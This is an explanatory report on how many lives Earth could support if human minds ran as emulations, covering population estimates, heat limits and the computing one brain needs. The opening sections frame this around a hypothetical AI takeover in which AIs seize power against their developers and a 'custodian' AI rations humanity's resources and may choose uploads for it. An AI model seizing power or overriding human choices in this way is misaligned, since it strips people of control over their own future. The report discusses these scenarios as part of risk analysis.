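# How many lives Earth alone could support if human minds ran on efficient computers

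## What is being compared, and why does it matter whether minds are digital?

Earth's carrying capacity is the number of people its resources can keep alive at one time, indefinitely. Estimates normally assume biological people, who need food, fresh water, room and a tolerable climate. A human mind running on a computer would instead need electricity, hardware and a way to shed heat, so there is no reason to expect the same number. Nobody has made such a mind yet. If someone does, Earth will have separate carrying capacities for biological and digital people, possibly many factors of ten apart.

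The difference matters to people who ask what might happen if humanity lost control of advanced AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "takeover" to mean that AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than by buying it from humans in deals the AIs largely honour. Humanity might then go extinct, or the AI might spare it, leave it the Earth and use the rest of the reachable universe for its own purposes. The odds are disputed. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, while Redwood Research guesses at a one-in-four chance of literal extinction after a takeover.

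A *custodian* is an AI that holds all effective power, keeps humanity alive and decides what resources humans may use. Life under a custodian could be comfortable. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature AI would have no use for humans, so it would have no motive to treat them the way factory farms treat animals, which suffer as a by-product of extracting something valuable from them. If the AI cared about humanity even slightly, it could provide excellent medicine, infrastructure and government using very few resources, because it would already know how. But matter and energy would still be scarce, and humanity would get very little of either.

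That small amount has to be compared with the *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use, which by the essay's estimate spans about four billion galaxies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts certain futures as existential catastrophes even though humanity survives in them. In one kind, which he calls flawed realisation, humanity attains advanced technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and can never correct this. Permanent confinement to one planet looks like a clear example.

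*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), by contrast, grants that the loss of control is very bad for "humanity" taken as a unit, but argues that almost all individuals already have little influence over their civilization and might notice little change. This argument concerns power and people who exist, so it doesn't address the lives that would have filled the other galaxies and now never will. Digital minds seem to offer a different consolation to someone who minds confinement mainly because of those missing lives. If the same planet can hold vastly more people in digital form, or people with much better lives, confinement may be a smaller loss than it looks.

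But the technology that would let Earth hold more minds would also let every other planet and star hold more. A digital Earth might therefore support far more lives than Earth does today and still be tiny compared with what humanity had lost.

### Digital minds and emulations

In this report, a digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, and whether it matters morally is a separate question. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* instead uses the term for an AI system when there is enough evidence that it matters morally for us to owe it some consideration, just as we should avoid hurting a comatose patient who may still feel pain. That definition suits the problem of how to treat uncertain cases, but the plainer one is more convenient for working out how many minds a planet can hold. The minds considered here are mostly human. Some would be copies of living people, and others would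 be new people with human faculties and wants but no biological original.

A *whole-brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thought and behaviour. *Uploading* a living person means making such a model of their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model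 would probably make one up, while an emulation would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there was none.

This bears directly on the counting. A planet that ran diary-style imitations could hold far fewer people than it seemed to, and perhaps none.

To emulate a brain, researchers record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive, map the wiring between them, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. Current electron-microscope methods of mapping destroy the brain, because technicians must preserve it after death and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured the individual firings of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Large computing clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons. For mammal brains,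 the main hardware bottlenecks are memory and the links between processors. Even with better machines, the models would lack data, because nobody can yet reliably infer what a neural circuit does from its wiring alone.

The most advanced attempts at brain emulation so far involve fruit flies. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company had not released the part that was new. That September, the release of a wiring diagram of the male fly's nervous system prompted a wave of videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber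 demonstration had said that it was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw". Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons as "out of reach" for now.

So the comparison has to assume a level of technology, usually what Bostrom calls technological maturity, where productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. At maturity, he argues, most inputs to production become interchangeable and come down to basic physical resources, with free energy (energy available to do work) as a hard limit. This makes it possible to estimate a digital population from energy and computing speed, without working out what the factories would cost.

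Whether minds are digital matters because it could change how many lives the same resources support. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a digital mind to live at a given standard for much less than a human body costs to keep, because virtual housing and travel are cheap and software does not fall ill, age or suffer from bad weather. They imagine an energy budget that could support either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Their figures are illustrative, and the true ratio depends on how much computing a mind needs and how efficiently a computer can supply it.

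### How many at once, how many ever, and how good

The claim that Earth could support a billion people gives the population at one moment, without specifying how long that population lasts or how well people live. A calculation by Bostrom for biological humans shows how much the population at one time can differ from the total number of lives. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he supposes that Earth stays habitable for at least another billion years, and he adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. A billion people for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives if each lasts roughly a century. This total is ten million times the population of 10^9 at any one time, because a billion years contains ten million centuries. Bostrom also expects these lives to be considerably better than the average life today, but neither figure measures quality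 of life.

The number 10^16 is a one followed by sixteen zeros. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting the second exponent from the first. Each step of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, called an *order of magnitude*. Estimates in this subject are rarely more precise than that, so an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters.

Ratios are easy to misread. Suppose a planet holds 10^10 people, some change could raise this to 10^16, and a wider civilization would have held 10^30. The change multiplies the planet's population by a million, but raises its share of the wider total only from 10^-20 to 10^-14, or one part in a hundred trillion. The gap between the planet and the wider civilization shrinks by nearly a third in orders of magnitude, from twenty to fourteen, but barely changes in number of people. All of these descriptions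 are correct, so a person can choose among them to make confinement to the planet sound almost harmless or like an almost total loss.

Digital minds add a variable that biological populations do not have, the speed at which they run:

years of life experienced = people alive at one time × duration × speed relative to a biological brain

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to the speed until the machines approach their technical limits. A computer able to run a thousand people at ordinary speed could then run one person a thousand times as fast, and the total experience per calendar year would be about the same. A population figure for digital minds therefore means little without a stated speed, and the speed of a biological brain is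 the natural one to use.

Years of experienced life are a safer measure than the number of lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if operators treated minds as firms now treat software, they would delete outdated ones and immediately replace them with newer editions. The number of lives would soar, but the average life would become very short, so the higher count would not be an improvement. It is also unclear whether an exact duplicate of a mind is a second person or the same person running twice, and neither measure settles this.

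Quality of life can't be reduced to a count. Two worlds with equal populations and lifespans could differ greatly in how much their inhabitants suffer, what they understand or whom they love. Being digital might change these things as much as it changes the numbers, for better or worse.

People who accept the same count of possible lives can still disagree about its moral value. Bostrom's argument uses a deliberately simplified ethics in which lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference whether a person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is good or bad only insofar as it is good or bad for somebody, so creating a trillion happy strangers does not compensate for any loss. Digital capacity still matters on this view, because software minds have no fixed lifespan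 and the amount of life open to them is proportional to the resources they control. A humanity confined to Earth could use its computing power to give existing people longer or faster lives.

### What "Earth alone" can mean

An AI that left humanity "the Earth" might mean the sunlight that continuously falls on the planet or the planet's enormous stock of matter, to use as humans liked. These two grants would support very different numbers of minds, so the comparison uses three cases to cover the range.

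With the *biosphere kept*, digital minds use only as much energy as a living Earth can tolerate, and forests, oceans and biological people continue alongside them. Waste heat sets this limit. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate faster.

In the *planet converted* case, all the sunlight that falls on Earth powers digital minds. The planet stays in its orbit, but plants no longer get sunlight, and the living world as we know it is gone. Any remaining biological people would need artificial shelter and would compete with the computers for energy.

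In the *planet dismantled* case, humanity rebuilds Earth's matter as a swarm of collectors and computers around the Sun, where it can use sunlight that now misses Earth. The grant covers the matter but arguably not the extra sunlight, which the custodian may well want for itself. Earth would also no longer exist as a planet, so humanity would be keeping it only in name.

Even the case where the biosphere is kept depends on the AI's restraint. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth. In reply to such worries, the discussion raises the possibility that humanity's share might be an allotment of computing spread through the AI's whole domain rather than a place. Confining humanity to Earth is therefore an assumption, but a useful one because it fixes the resources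 precisely enough to calculate with.

An AI might also be the one to choose digital life for humanity. Redwood Research ranks the ways an AI could spare people by how much each would require of it. Preserving Earth's environment would require the most, keeping biological humans alive in shelters would require less, and keeping people only as uploads would require the least. An AI willing to do only the minimum might therefore choose uploads. Redwood counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, so the comparison between a biological and a digital Earth is simplest if people enter digital form willingly.

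Two further assumptions hold throughout. The first is that only human lives count, whether biological or digital. The AI's activities in other galaxies are given no value, although they might have some. The second is that the custodian can enforce any limit it sets. Humans cannot escape to another star or secretly use a planet's worth of computers to build a rival AI, and they do not regain any power by uploading. The custodian therefore decides how many minds run on Earth, within the limits set by energy, matter and heat.

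## How many people could Earth support biologically, and how well could they live?

The obvious baseline for a digital Earth is the number of biological people the planet will probably hold anyway. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, and the UN expects that number to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a copy of the UN's press release. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. These figures were still in use in July 2026, when Buchholz's *Global population growth is slowing* (2026) dated the peak to 2084.

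Other researchers expect an earlier peak, some at a lower population and some at a higher one. According to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast that the population will reach about 9 billion by 2056 and then decline, because birth rates are falling in 219 of the 236 countries they examined. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) fitted a model in which growth slows as the population rises, and got a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. All of these peaks are 10^10 to the nearest power of ten.

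The UN expects population growth to stop because people are having fewer children. Food has little to do with it, so the projected peak isn't a carrying capacity. The demographer Cohen (2017) points out in *How many people can the Earth support?* that populations often grow fastest in poor countries with the least food and slowest in rich countries with plenty. Estimates of how many people Earth could hold if they kept having children vary enormously.

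### Why estimates of the limit disagree

The usual method is to pick one resource that everybody needs, most often food, work out the most Earth could produce in a year, and divide by the least one person needs. Goff (2025), in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, connects this with Liebig's law of the minimum, the nineteenth-century principle that growth depends on whichever necessary resource is scarcest. Picking fresh water, land or energy instead will give a different number, and overlooking the scarcest resource will give one that is too high.

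More fundamentally, both numbers in the division depend on what people choose. Cohen says that food production depends on crops, irrigation, credit and trade, among other things, and that how much people need depends partly on culture. Goff describes a study in which the farmland of the lower 48 American states could feed 402 million people on today's diet and 807 million on a diet with dairy products but no meat. By Cohen's figures, the world's farmers grow about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year, enough energy for 10 to 12 billion people, but in 2015–16 people ate only 43 per cent of the cereals directly and another 36 per cent fed animals.

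At least three estimates of how many people Earth could support are based on Holland. In 1679 the microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek gave all the world's land Holland's population density and got 13.4 billion. The economist Colin Clark, in Time's *POPULATION*, calculated that Earth could support 28 billion if everyone farmed as well as the Dutch. Pueyo, in *100 billion humans*, applies the density of the modern Netherlands, about 545 people per square kilometre, and gets 70 billion. The highest of these estimates is about five times the lowest. Density is risky to extrapolate, because a crowded city can live off land elsewhere and Earth as a whole cannot. Discover's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* mentions that Hong Kong, with more than 14,000 people per square mile, doesn't depend on its own topsoil.

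Cohen counts at least ninety further estimates since van Leeuwenhoek's, ranging from less than one billion to more than a billion billion billion. The top of that range can't be right for biological people, because 10^27 of them at 50 kilograms each would weigh about eight thousand times as much as the Earth. The estimates have also spread further apart over time, whereas estimates of a constant of nature would normally converge. Cohen concludes that many of the answers are badly wrong or that there is no single right one. He calls human carrying capacity a specious metaphor taken from the management of deer and cattle, which, unlike people, don't choose how much to consume.

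The estimates vary widely, but Pueyo finds that the most common value is about 8 billion, roughly the current population. He suspects that analysts see present problems and conclude that the world must be full. *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population* (van den Bergh and Rietveld, 2004) combines 69 studies into several estimates of the limit, some of them lower than the population then forecast for 2050.

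The lowest estimates mostly measure what Earth can sustain if people go on living roughly as they do. Bradshaw and colleagues get 2.5 billion by fitting their model to the period before about 1962, when growth was still faster at larger population sizes. They say Earth can't sustain even today's population unless societies greatly change how they live. Goff describes another estimate, of 3.1 billion, based on comparing humanity's demands on nature with what nature regenerates. He objects that it leaves no room for technology to reduce the damage each person does. Ignoring such improvements may be reasonable for the next few decades, but it makes little sense for a planet in the care of a superintelligent AI. Estimates based on a specified technology, checked against physics, are more useful here. They also partly avoid Cohen's objection, because their choices are explicit.

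### The energy budget of one person

Cohen puts the average physiological requirement at 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, or about 100 to 120 watts of continuous power. Growing that much food takes far more energy in sunlight, because plants store at most a few per cent of the sunlight they receive, and crops usually store much less over a whole year. Sunlight at the surface averages around 200 watts per square metre. A field that turned 1 per cent of it into food would yield 2 watts per square metre, so one person would need about 50 square metres.

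In 1967 the agronomist C. T. de Wit made a calculation of this kind for all the world's land and got about a trillion (10^12) people. Eating de Wit's ration, that many people would consume about 0.9 watts per square metre of land, or roughly half a per cent of the sunlight. This doesn't fit Goff's report that de Wit assumed plants turn a quarter of the incoming sunlight into food.

De Wit's estimate of a trillion people left no land for homes because crops covered all of it. When he set aside 750 square metres per person for homes and other uses, the limit dropped to 146 billion, and at 1,500 square metres it was 79 billion. A 2011 calculation by Franck and colleagues, also in Goff's survey, gives a limit of 282 billion, or 150 billion if people spare the rain forests and the northern forests. If they raise animals on pasture, the limit is at most 96 billion. Binder and colleagues estimated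 in 2020 that demonstrated technology could feed at least 200 billion people and ideal technology "tens of trillions". The higher figure is roughly what results if plants cover land and sea and turn 3 per cent of all the sunlight into food.

But food is a small part of the energy a comfortable person uses. Goff cites an estimate of 11,000 watts for a contemporary American, about a hundred times the food energy. Ten billion people living at that rate would need 1.1 × 10^14 watts, which is five or six times what humanity uses today but only about 0.1% of the 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the surface. A trillion such people would need about a tenth of the sunlight, and ten trillion would need slightly more than all of it. If people could live on 100 watts of food and nothing else, and could make food from sunlight without any losses, the same sunlight would support 10^15 people, about a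 hundred times as many as at the American rate.

### A trillion people in comfort

The most careful attempt to combine a very large population with comfort is the physicist Marchetti's *On 10^12* (1978), published in a journal the next year as *10^12* (1979). Marchetti picked a trillion people because the number was unrealistic and would strain every resource, then tried to design a world that could hold them permanently. A third would live on land and the rest in floating cities. The average density would be about 2,000 people per square kilometre across the whole globe, but he wanted to build on only a tenth of the surface and leave everything else wild. The built-up tenth would have about 20,000 people per square kilometre, roughly the density of Paris.

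Marchetti gives each person 10 kilowatts, mostly from nuclear power, and derives this figure from the planet's heat balance. Heat from reactors would add to the warmth from sunlight, so people would have to compensate by reflecting more sunlight back into space. If the Earth's surface reflected an extra 10 per cent of the incoming 200 watts per square metre, people could release 20 watts of heat per square metre. At 500 square metres per person, this is 10 kilowatts each. He also expects machines to use energy ten times as efficiently as they did in the 1970s, so 10 kilowatts would provide as much comfort as 100 kilowatts did then.

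Food takes only half a kilowatt of each person's 10 kilowatts, because his trillion people don't depend on farms. Reactors split water to make hydrogen, and microbes that feed on the hydrogen combine it with carbon dioxide and minerals to make protein and fat. He compares cooking with these ingredients to making fine cheeses and wines from two bland liquids, and imagines people growing strawberries on their walls for pleasure. They recycle nearly all their water and materials.

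His conclusion is that "a trillion people can live beautifully on the Earth, for an unlimited time". The "unlimited time" depends on people learning to use most other elements as nuclear fuel, because by his own arithmetic the uranium in the sea would last a thousand years. The heat balance is also tighter than he suggests. If people build on only a tenth of the surface, even perfect mirrors on every roof would raise the planet's reflectivity by slightly less than the ten points he needs, because the surface underneath already reflects some light. People would have to brighten some of the wild area too, or use a bit less energy. Neither problem makes the design unworkable, and a mature civilization could collect sunlight instead of mining uranium.

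Dense cities wouldn't necessarily make the trillion people miserable, since people pay a great deal to live in Paris. But they would lose solitude. If everyone spent one day a year in the wild parts of the land, about 2.7 billion people would be there on any given day, or around 20 per square kilometre. That is slightly less dense than Sweden, so those areas could be pleasant but wouldn't be wilderness.

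### Fremlin's heat limit

In 1964, when the world had about 3 billion people and their number was doubling every 37 years, the British physicist John Fremlin asked in *New Scientist* how long this growth could continue. He was very confident that people would find ways to produce enough food, and concluded that heat would set the final limit. The stages below follow *Time*'s report on his article, which described him as only half joking. The population in the top row is 3 billion doubled seven times, and the areas are the Earth's whole surface, including the sea, divided by the number of people.

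| What people do to make room | Population | Surface per person |
|---|---|---|
| Farm all crop land intensively, give up meat, exterminate land wildlife, harvest the sea efficiently | 4 × 10^11 | 1,300 m² |
| Replace sea life with edible plankton | 3 × 10^12 | 170 m² |
| Warm the poles with satellite mirrors | 1.5 × 10^13 | 34 m² |
| Synthesise food from energy, minerals and waste | 10^15 | 0.5 m² |
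| Live in air-conditioned buildings of 2,000 storeys | 6 × 10^16 | 0.008 m² |

At 400 billion people, no land animals are left except humans and the animals they choose to keep. Each person has about 400 square metres of land, most of it under crops, so homes have to be small or stacked. By 3 trillion, the fish and whales are gone too, and people eat mostly plankton. The mirrors then make the polar regions as warm as the equator, which would presumably melt the ice caps and flood some of the land needed for farming.

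At 10^15 people, there are two for every square metre of the globe, so they must live indoors in layers, and the raw materials for their food include human corpses. At 6 × 10^16, there are 120 people per square metre. Spread over 2,000 floors, each has at most 17 square metres, about the size of a bedroom, including the space taken up by machinery and walls. Movement is rationed because it generates heat. The bodies alone give off about sixty times as much heat per square metre as the average sunlight, and the planet's outer skin has to glow orange-red to radiate it all away. With uninterrupted doubling, humanity would reach this population in 890 years.

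The stages could come in a different order. In Fremlin's scenario, people kill the wildlife early because they still get their food from fields and seas. If they switched to synthetic food at the beginning, as Marchetti proposes, the population could reach a trillion with most of the surface still wild.

Badescu and Cathcart used the same approach in 2006 but reached lower limits because they allowed less heat. According to Goff, they calculated a limit of 1.3 × 10^15 people if the surroundings may be no hotter than 27 °C, and 1.6 to 4.0 × 10^15 with a planet-wide system of heat pumps. Goff says that both they and Fremlin counted only the 100 watts from each human body and left out industry. If each person used 11,000 watts, as an American does, Fremlin's heat limit would fall to about 5 × 10^14 and the 27-degree limit to about 10^13.

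Fremlin didn't recommend any of this. He thought people were free to choose "at what population density we want to call a halt". The geochemist Harrison Brown had similarly written in *The Challenge of Man's Future* that Earth could provide for far more people if they accepted close crowding, unfamiliar food and the loss of simple luxuries.

Crowding would make life worse gradually. If people still grow their food in fields, the trade-offs become serious at around 10^11 people, when adding more means less forest, less meat or smaller gardens. With synthetic food and Marchetti's cities, people could probably avoid most of these sacrifices until the population reached about 10^12. Beyond 10^13, there isn't enough sunlight for everyone to use as much energy as an American does, so further growth directly reduces comfort.

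### What ten billion people could have

Ten billion people could avoid all of these sacrifices, and their lives could improve a lot. Average life expectancy rose from 46 years in the early 1950s to 70 in the early 2010s, according to UN estimates that Cohen cites. A good deal of misery could end without new technology. Farmers already grew enough grain for everyone in 2017, yet nearly 800 million people were undernourished and almost a quarter of children under five were stunted.

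Material abundance looks feasible too. Tom Chivers quotes an estimate that the average person now has nearly 700 times as much useful energy as in 1800. Prospect's *Worldly wealth* argues that no insuperable physical or ecological barrier prevents 9 billion people from living roughly like today's rich, with technology only slightly better than ours. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* predicts that living standards will keep rising unless people do something remarkably foolish, such as fighting a nuclear war. With a superintelligent AI in charge, living standards could rise much further. One per cent of the sunlight at Earth's surface would give each of ten billion people 100 kilowatts, nine times what an American uses, although the heat might cause climate problems.

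Staying healthy for longer might matter more than wealth. In rich countries, a ten-year-old has roughly a one in ten thousand chance of dying in any given year. If medicine could stop ageing and keep everyone at that level of risk, the average life would last about ten thousand years. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but the energy budget doesn't rule it out. However, a steady population of 10^10 could then have only about a million births a year, compared with more than a hundred million now. Earth would support the same total years of life, divided among far fewer people. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would probably welcome this, but someone who wants many different people to have a chance to live might not.

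Cohen sorts proposals about population into three schools. The "bigger pie" school wants more technology, the "fewer forks" school wants fewer people or less consumption, and the "better manners" school wants fairer rules and less violence. A benevolent superintelligence could serve the first school's aim by greatly increasing production, and the third's by preventing wars and making sure that food reaches the hungry, though people would have to accept it as referee. How many people to have would still be a choice, and a superintelligence acting as custodian might not leave that choice to humans.

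Some goods would stay scarce whatever the AI did. Only so many people can live in the old centre of Venice, and no technology can make a particular person love you back. Temperament also matters, since plenty of rich, healthy people are unhappy. Much better treatment of depression and chronic pain could help enormously, but it's hard to say how much better experience could get for people with ordinary human brains.

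Cohen sees the quality of people's lives as the crux of the population question, and he includes in it the ability to work with dignity and some sense that one's life has meaning. If an AI did every useful job better than people can, it could undermine both, even while providing everything else. The problem looks manageable, because retired people and amateur musicians find meaning in things that others could do better, but humanity as a whole has never had to live this way.

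Two numbers can represent a biological Earth in comparisons with a digital one. The first is 10^10 people living well, with long, healthy lives and plenty of everything that can be made plentiful. The second is an extreme upper bound, Fremlin's 6 × 10^16, at which people are alive but have lost almost everything that makes life good. This bound is very generous to biology, because feeding that many people would take about sixty times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. They would have to use nuclear fuel, which would eventually run out. Sunlight alone could support at most about 10^15 people, even if all of it were perfectly converted into food.

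## How much computing does one human mind need?

The brain uses about 20 of the roughly 100 watts of food energy that a biological person needs. A digital person's electricity use is harder to estimate. Engineers can keep making computers more efficient until they reach physical limits, but the amount of computing a mind requires depends on how brains work, which neuroscientists still understand poorly.

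Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written in a form like scientific notation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 can do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten running at that speed would reach 10^15.

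Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough, which could be far more than the minimum. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the study, he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks can make a bridge, though fewer might do. He also warns that the experts he happened to interview may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

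### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on an estimate built up from the brain's parts. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels along its output fibre to its synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that processes inside a cell affect the brain's performance only if they change the signals the cell sends. If so, a model that gets the signals right could leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

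If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes every second. Working out the effect of each spike takes about 1 FLOP in the simplest models, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effects are more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which adds another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

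Learning changes the synapses, but mostly more slowly than spikes travel, so Carlsmith expects it to fit within the same range. Brains also use other signals, including weak electric fields and chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. He guesses that these add little to the total, even if they matter, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than signals at synapses.

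His firing rates may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from clinical patients, often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second. An average of 4 across the whole brain would quadruple the upper end of the synapse estimate, which hardly matters at this level of precision.

How the software handles synapses matters much more. Simulations typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. Even at 1 FLOP per update, the synapses alone would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-driven program updates them only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computing by a factor of about 100 or more, though the savings shrink in dense networks that fire a lot. Carlsmith's range effectively assumes event-driven software.

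### Checking the estimate against the eye and the energy bill

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job software can already do, measure how much computing the software uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. The retina is a popular choice because its job seems relatively clear. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

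But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more accurately need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The networks may use far more computing than the task requires, since nobody designed them to use as little as possible.

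Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than classify pictures, and the network makes mistakes that people don't. He supposes that classifying pictures uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and varying them gives estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

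The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing a mind needs. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the same power could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits in current computers, it could do only about 10^19. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain doesn't have to work by doing FLOPs, and in theory even complicated computations can erase very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks a mind is unlikely to need more, partly because the brain's cells probably use much more than the minimum energy on each step that a computer would need to copy.

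Comparing how fast brains and computers move information between their parts gives conflicting answers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no faster than the $10,000 graphics chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as a step through a network and compared the brain's rate of steps with that of supercomputers. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate. The second assumes that brains have the same ratio of calculation to communication as supercomputers, and there is little reason to expect this.

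All these methods rely on guesses about what the brain is doing, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, 10^15 is near the middle of the estimates, and most of the arguments for a much higher number depend on particular ways of copying the brain that may be wasteful.

### How much detail would an emulation need?

Carlsmith asks about performing tasks, but an emulation must also reproduce the processes behind that performance. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, distinguishes emulating a brain from emulating a particular person and notes that the detail needed depends on what counts as success. Its estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

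Much of this range comes from how finely the model represents the brain. The figures below are Zanichelli and colleagues' values for the computing needed per neuron, multiplied by the brain's 86 billion neurons. This calculation assumes that the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of compartments, and it leaves out synapses.

| Model of each neuron | What it represents | FLOP/s for all neurons |
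|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | A voltage that builds up, leaks away and triggers a spike at a threshold | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | The channels in the cell's membrane that open and close to produce the spike | About 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | The same, with separate voltages in the main parts of the cell | About 4 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | The same, following the cell's fine branches | About 10^20 |

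Simulating individual atoms would take vastly more computing. Simulations of the channels in a neuron's membrane usually cover nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but many of the important processes take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. A computer that could run 10^15 people at 10^15 FLOP/s each could run only one person at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

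This level of detail looks unnecessary because the brain is itself noisy. Molecules in a warm cell constantly jostle one another, yet people keep their memories and personalities. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. A good emulation therefore wouldn't need to track the position of every molecule. It might well need to include the number of receptors of each type at a synapse, or the amount of dopamine nearby, but a computer can store these as ordinary numbers and update them fairly slowly.

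That leaves room for disagreement about the middle of the range. The consensus at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons in some detail, which would take more computing than the simplest spiking models. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and think only experiments can settle how much detail is necessary. Even the more complex of their two reference models, with five compartments per neuron, leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a person emulated with it could think but couldn't remember anything new for long.

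Researchers also disagree about the body. Some argue that hormones and the feel of one's own limbs are part of who a person is, so an upload would need a close copy of their original body. Others reply that people lose limbs or have their inner ears replaced without becoming someone else. If they are right, a fairly generic virtual body would be enough, provided the emulated brain could adapt to it.

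### Memory

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse simulation needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10 petabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in a large brain simulation. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom's range is again much wider, from about 6 × 10^14 bytes to more than 10^27.

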